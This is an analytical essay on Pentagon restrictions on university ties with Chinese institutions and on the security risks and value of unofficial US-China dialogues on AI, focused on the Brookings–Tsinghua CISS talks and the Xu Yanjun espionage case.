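In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 US universities to audit their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-sponsored language and culture centres. The universities had about two weeks to report which ties they had found and which they had ended, or risk losing funding. *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026), an Associated Press report, cited an unnamed official who said Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins were among the 30. Physics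 World noted that the Pentagon had not explained why it chose these universities, and that the administration had already attacked prominent universities over antisemitism and diversity policies. It is therefore hard to tell how far the selection reflected risk.

The results came on 19 October. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported that all 30 universities had fully dealt with their ties to listed institutions and had together taken more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some of these were precautionary and concerned bodies that were not on the list. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) described them as more than 80 terminated collaborations with Chinese entities of concern, although the list also covers Russia and Iran. The total averages fewer than three actions per university, and it is a poor measure of how much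 risk the audits removed because an action might close a busy laboratory or cancel a dormant exchange agreement.

Moolenaar had asked for a much longer list five days earlier. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026), he wanted it to include 58 universities, 62 laboratories, 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 22 talent recruitment programmes. He also wants to bar anyone funded by the China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese students to go abroad, from Pentagon-funded research. When the audit results came out, the July list was still the latest version. Moolenaar's proposed SIRA Act would stop all federal research money from supporting work with bodies on US restricted lists.

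His request covers universities that SASTIND co-supervises or supports. Listing them on that basis would greatly change what the list means. A SASTIND agreement may cover only a few fields at a university, so the listing would apply to many departments that do no defence work.

### Does open publication settle the matter?

Universities can cite National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. It holds that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify whatever it needs to keep secret. The argument is that if results appear in a journal, the PLA can read them without a co-author, so a ban deprives American scientists of a partner without keeping any information from the PLA.

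The committee replies in *Fox in the Henhouse* that the word "fundamental" describes how scientists intend to share research and does not remove its military uses. It points out that individual scientists or programme managers often decide whether the label applies. Both have an incentive to use it, because scientists want to publish and managers want many applicants. The Pentagon also funds research to equip its forces, so it presumably expects some military use even from basic work.

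Its best point is that a partner may learn things that never reach the journal, by handling the equipment, seeing raw data and failed experiments, and asking questions while the work is going on. Joske made the same argument about training. It is a good answer where a visitor spends a year in a laboratory, but much weaker where the co-authors only exchanged drafts of a mathematical paper. The Section 1286 ban applies to both because it depends on the partner's employer, not the form of the work.

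Bans also have drawbacks. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) cites experts who say the "steady erosion" of research ties harms both countries. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of politicising "normal" academic exchanges. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told the Associated Press that most of its members had already moved away from listed partners. She feared that the government would hold them liable for partnerships older than the list. The committee, by contrast, objects that the Pentagon has exempted older grants from newer rules.

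Another possible harm is discrimination against researchers of Chinese origin. In *Research Security* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on agencies to assess their safeguards against it. The committee responds that Beijing singles out people of Chinese heritage, while Washington investigates conduct. This response addresses the US government's motives, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work.

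The committee also rejects the claim that American scientists gain as much from these partnerships as the Chinese do, saying it knows of no comprehensive study that has interviewed the scientists or traced what they learned. This is a fair objection, but the same lack of evidence weakens the committee's own claim that the Pentagon has "very likely subsidized" the PLA's modernization. Neither side's gains have been measured, so nobody can tell which side benefits more.

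The likely harm to American science depends on how far a ban reaches. Papers with the PLA's own institutions are such a small part of joint work with China that giving them up would do very little harm. Cutting off all of SASTIND's partner universities, which include Tsinghua and Peking, would do far more, and the benefit is much harder to show.

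## Whether the case applies to dialogues about AI

In 2018, Joske approved of open exchanges between militaries but contrasted them with the PLA's research visits. Scientists on those visits had little or no contact with the host country's armed forces, and some hid their military posts, so the visits did nothing to help the two militaries understand each other.

Dialogues about AI resemble both research collaboration and military exchanges. Like military exchanges, they are meant to build mutual understanding and don't involve long stays in a laboratory. But most participants are academics and former officials rather than serving officers, and they usually meet in private. Joske's reason for approving of military exchanges applies to these dialogues, though they are less open than the exchanges he had in mind.

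### The Pentagon's listing of CISS

One of the longest-running AI dialogues is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). China-US Focus dates it to 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk unofficially. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West.

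Hass and Kahl (2024) wrote in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the Brookings and CISS teams had met quietly in neutral countries, with money from two private foundations. The teams wanted to learn how each side decides to use AI in national security systems and whether the two could agree on limits. Ryan Hass worked on China policy at the White House, and Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief.

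The Pentagon added CISS to the Section 1286 list on 24 June 2025, according to UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list*, and CISS is still on the July 2026 version. The Pentagon has not published a specific reason for listing CISS. It generally lists institutions because of the risk to US-funded research, which is a puzzling reason to list a centre that works on foreign and security policy, unless the Pentagon knows something it has not disclosed.

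The listing restricts only Pentagon-funded research, so it doesn't cover a dialogue that foundations pay for. But the Department of War also warns researchers about working with people from listed institutions, without defining collaboration or mentioning dialogues, so an AI scientist with a defence grant might reasonably decline to attend. Former diplomats have less to lose by attending, so the warning could leave a dialogue with fewer people who understand the technology.

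That may be partly intentional. Former US Commerce Department official Nazak Nikakhtar told Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, that the Pentagon uses "name and shame" designations to signal risk, and that its lists impose fewer legal duties than the Entity List.

### How an invitation becomes an approach

The Xu Yanjun case is the best-documented example of a Chinese intelligence officer using academic hospitality, and a jury has heard the charges in the 2018 indictment. In *United States v. Xu* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit describes how he worked.

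Xu worked for the Jiangsu provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security, and his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to give talks in China, paid for their travel and paid them a fee afterwards. Before a visit, Xu told Chinese specialists which technology he wanted. The specialists met the guest, then assessed what they had obtained and what to ask for next. Some of them had ties to Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of the Seven Sons.

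In March 2017 a man who claimed to run the university's international exchange office contacted David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, through LinkedIn and invited him to speak there. Zheng replied that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before the trip he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer. In China his host introduced Xu as "Qu Hui", an official of a provincial science association, and gave Zheng $3,500. Xu invited him to come back.

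The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. He proposed another exchange at the FBI's direction, and Xu asked Zheng to bring his work computer to Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. An American jury convicted him on all four counts of conspiracy and attempted theft, the judge sentenced him to 20 years, and the appeals court upheld the judgment in July 2024. Four months later, Biden's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) cut the sentence to time served, on condition that Xu leave the United States for good. The clemency was part of a deal that freed three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

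Xu sought particular trade secrets and generally targeted people with connections to China. A retired diplomat at a conference on AI risk has few such secrets, but an engineer from a leading AI company would be an obvious target. It is also hard to know how far Xu would have got with Zheng if the FBI had not stepped in, because Xu asked for Zheng's work computer only after Zheng had begun cooperating with the FBI. A retired CIA counterintelligence chief testified that all intelligence services recruit in the same step-by-step way, so Chinese participants have similar reasons to be careful around Americans.

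China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds to the worry. It requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese academic asked to report on a meeting could hardly refuse. But the law isn't evidence that anyone has made such a request, and refusing would have been difficult before 2017 too.

Military ties are also a poor guide to this risk. The Section 1286 list includes the University of International Relations in Beijing, which has long had links to the Ministry of State Security. An organiser who looked only for weapons laboratories could easily mistake it for an ordinary school for diplomats.

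In his later book, *Spies and Lies* (2022), Joske argues that officers of China's Ministry of State Security worked behind bodies that foreigners took for independent think tanks or cultural exchange centres. One was the China Reform Forum, which promoted the idea of China's "peaceful rise". Joske says the officers wanted to influence what important foreigners believed about China as well as to collect information. It is hard to establish how much they changed anyone's mind, since foreigners had other reasons for optimism about China at the time. Still, the book qualifies Joske's approval of open exchanges, because an exchange is not open if the guests do not know who is running it.

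### What an AI dialogue could reveal

Published work is the least of the problem, because participants lose nothing by discussing a paper that anyone can read.

Private views are more valuable, because a careful listener could learn which risks worry American experts, what limits they might accept and where they disagree with their own government. But the organisers want to convey some of this. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has taken part in the CISS dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue should give governments new ideas where appropriate. Participants must therefore expect Chinese officials to hear what they say, and the main danger is that someone says more than they meant to.

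The contacts made at a dialogue may matter more than anything in the minutes. Xu needed to know which engineer worked on which component, and a guest list and a few dinner conversations can provide similar information about AI companies. Someone who was never at the meeting might make an approach months later.

Unpublished methods would be the most damaging loss. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes the spread of knowledge about how to build dangerous systems from the unintended disclosure of how capable a country's systems already are. Methods can leak even when participants discuss only safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes models easier to control, which reduces some risks, but it also makes them more useful,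 including for military work.

A participant might disclose capabilities in the hope that frankness will build trust, or because it is hard to discuss research priorities without hinting at results. A rival could then exploit a known weakness, or act more boldly once it knew what it faced. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure would speed up an AI race. In one formal model they cite, knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one this happens only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

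US export law already restricts some dialogues about AI. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that works with many foreign scientists, on the Entity List. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chinese Companies Added to the US Blacklist in 2025* (2025), the stated reason was that the institute had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization. American scientists may still meet its staff and discuss published research. But telling a foreigner about controlled technology can count as exporting it, so an engineer who described a company's unpublished method to the institute's staff might need a licence. The listing probably also makes cautious employers reluctant to send anyone to meetings that the rules allow.

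### Who gains standing, and from whom

The other worry is that a respected American partner makes a listed institution look respectable too, and CISS does gain something from this. In the summer of 2026, a year after the Pentagon listed it, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, appeared on stage with Edelman at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva. Hass, who interviewed Edelman for the Brookings podcast, called their appearance "a powerful visual". Diplomats in the audience could have taken CISS for a mainstream research centre whose views on AI deserve a hearing. That may help Beijing in debates about how to govern AI, but it is hard to see how it would improve the PLA's weapons.

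Critics of talks with China often raise a different objection. Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes object to making concessions just to get China to take part. They cite Republicans on the House Select Committee and an article on the views of Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Because this objection is to the concessions, it would apply equally to a Chinese partner with no military ties.

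The US and Chinese governments now give each other far more recognition than a think tank could. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last such talks were in May 2024. Hass described that meeting as "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

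US and Chinese officials held a first AI session in September as part of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. After Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the governments would establish a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks had not yet taken place. Officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

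The Pentagon is warning American researchers away from CISS just as the White House begins official talks on a subject that CISS has discussed with Americans for seven years. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, since a government may want to hold the talks itself. But the president has received Xi in Washington and put AI on the agenda, which makes it hard to argue that a seminar in Munich legitimizes China's position on AI.

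### Why organisers want people close to the military

A dialogue about military AI is of little use unless some participants can influence how a military uses it. CISS's fellows include Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel. Such a military tie would be a reason for suspicion in a joint laboratory, but for talks on how to avoid an accidental war, it is one of the better reasons to choose CISS over a university department with no access to the government.

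Edelman defends the talks on the grounds of "mutual interest", such as keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, which doesn't require trusting the other side. He also argues that unofficial experts can spend a hundred hours on a problem when busy officials cannot, and can try out ideas that governments are free to disown. This is plausible, though Edelman has a stake in the project. Hass admits that some meetings seem to produce no progress.

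In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and CISS teams had been exploring limits of this kind. Proof that the two governments got the idea from the teams would be good evidence of the dialogue's value, but officials were also discussing nuclear risks through their own channels, so it may have come from there.

Edelman also compares the talks to those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The closest unofficial precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957. Many participants had worked on weapons or advised their governments, and the Soviet delegates needed official approval to attend. In 1961, staff of a US Senate internal security subcommittee attacked the conferences as useful to Soviet propaganda. Critics today raise much the same objection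 about legitimization. Historians give Pugwash some credit for preparing the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, but they cannot say how much it contributed, because the governments were negotiating as well.

Pugwash is less reassuring about leaks, because governments owned the nuclear weapons and had strict rules about what their scientists could say. As Edelman himself observes, no state has a monopoly on AI, which is largely the work of private companies. A technically serious AI dialogue may need company engineers, whose knowledge is valuable both commercially and militarily.

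### The Munich round of February 2026

CISS and Brookings held the fourteenth round of their dialogue in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026) reports that more than 40 people attended. They worked on defining "loss of control", which usually refers to an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop, and on sorting AI risks into levels. They also discussed misuse by non-state actors, the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security, and alignment, which is making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

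Very little of what these dialogues cover would transfer military skill. Agreeing on a definition of "loss of control", for example, doesn't teach either delegation how to build anything. Alignment is the most likely exception, because training methods can make a model more capable as well as safer, so the risk there depends largely on whether participants kept to published work. Guest and Williams count possible routes to catastrophic misuse among the lower-risk topics. That seems right for a general outline, but a detailed recipe for a biological attack would be dangerous to share with anyone.

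Intelligence-gathering is a more serious concern. Two days with some 40 specialists is long enough to find out who has influence, who works with which company and who might welcome an invitation to Beijing.

The record on concealment is mixed. CISS used its own name and its link to Tsinghua is public, which is quite unlike a PLA university using an institute that exists only on paper. But its account names neither the participants nor their employers, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone came from NUDT or another PLA university, though the organisers presumably know. If a PLA researcher attended under a true affiliation, the meeting would come closer to the military exchanges that Joske supported.

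CISS could gain some prestige by advertising another meeting with a famous American partner, but the gain is small after thirteen earlier rounds. Of the critics' four complaints, only the worry about intelligence still applies strongly to the Munich meeting, and it would apply to almost any Chinese partner, whether or not that partner had defence laboratories.

### Safeguards

Organisers can limit what a meeting reveals by agreeing on the topics beforehand. Guest and Williams suggest subjects that people can discuss without revealing technical secrets, such as how companies assess a model before release, what each country has learned from regulating AI, and which "red lines" developers should never cross. For technical topics, they favour methods that add little to a system's power, such as detecting abnormal behaviour.

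MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a similarly narrow agenda for the official talks. They would leave out export controls and access to American models, and send technical experts along with senior officials. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use as a model the agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in talking. This evidence about how to keep talks going has little bearing on whether they leak information.

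Neutral venues make it harder for either government to search hotel rooms and computers, but they offer limited protection. When Zheng said he could not return to China, Xu was willing to travel to Europe to meet him.

Joske pointed out that partners cannot take sensible precautions if they do not know whom they are meeting. Disclosing affiliations would address this. For a dialogue, that would mean giving both teams a list of every participant's current and past employers, even if the public never sees it. Joske also wanted a standing committee through which security officials and university leaders could share information. A briefing before the trip and a conversation afterwards would serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

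Zheng's case suggests what such a briefing should cover. He knew he was not allowed to share GE's secrets and had said so to his host, yet he took company files with him and told nobody at work about the invitation. Participants in an AI dialogue could agree to travel without company files and to report any later offer of a paid talk. These rules would be easy to adopt, but they depend on people following them even when an offer is flattering.

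There is little evidence that any of this prevents espionage. Guest and Williams chose their topics by reasoning about what each would require people to reveal. They left out whether attending makes someone a target, and said they would welcome research on it. The Brookings dialogue has lasted seven years, so both sides evidently find it worthwhile, but that does not rule out a successful intelligence operation.
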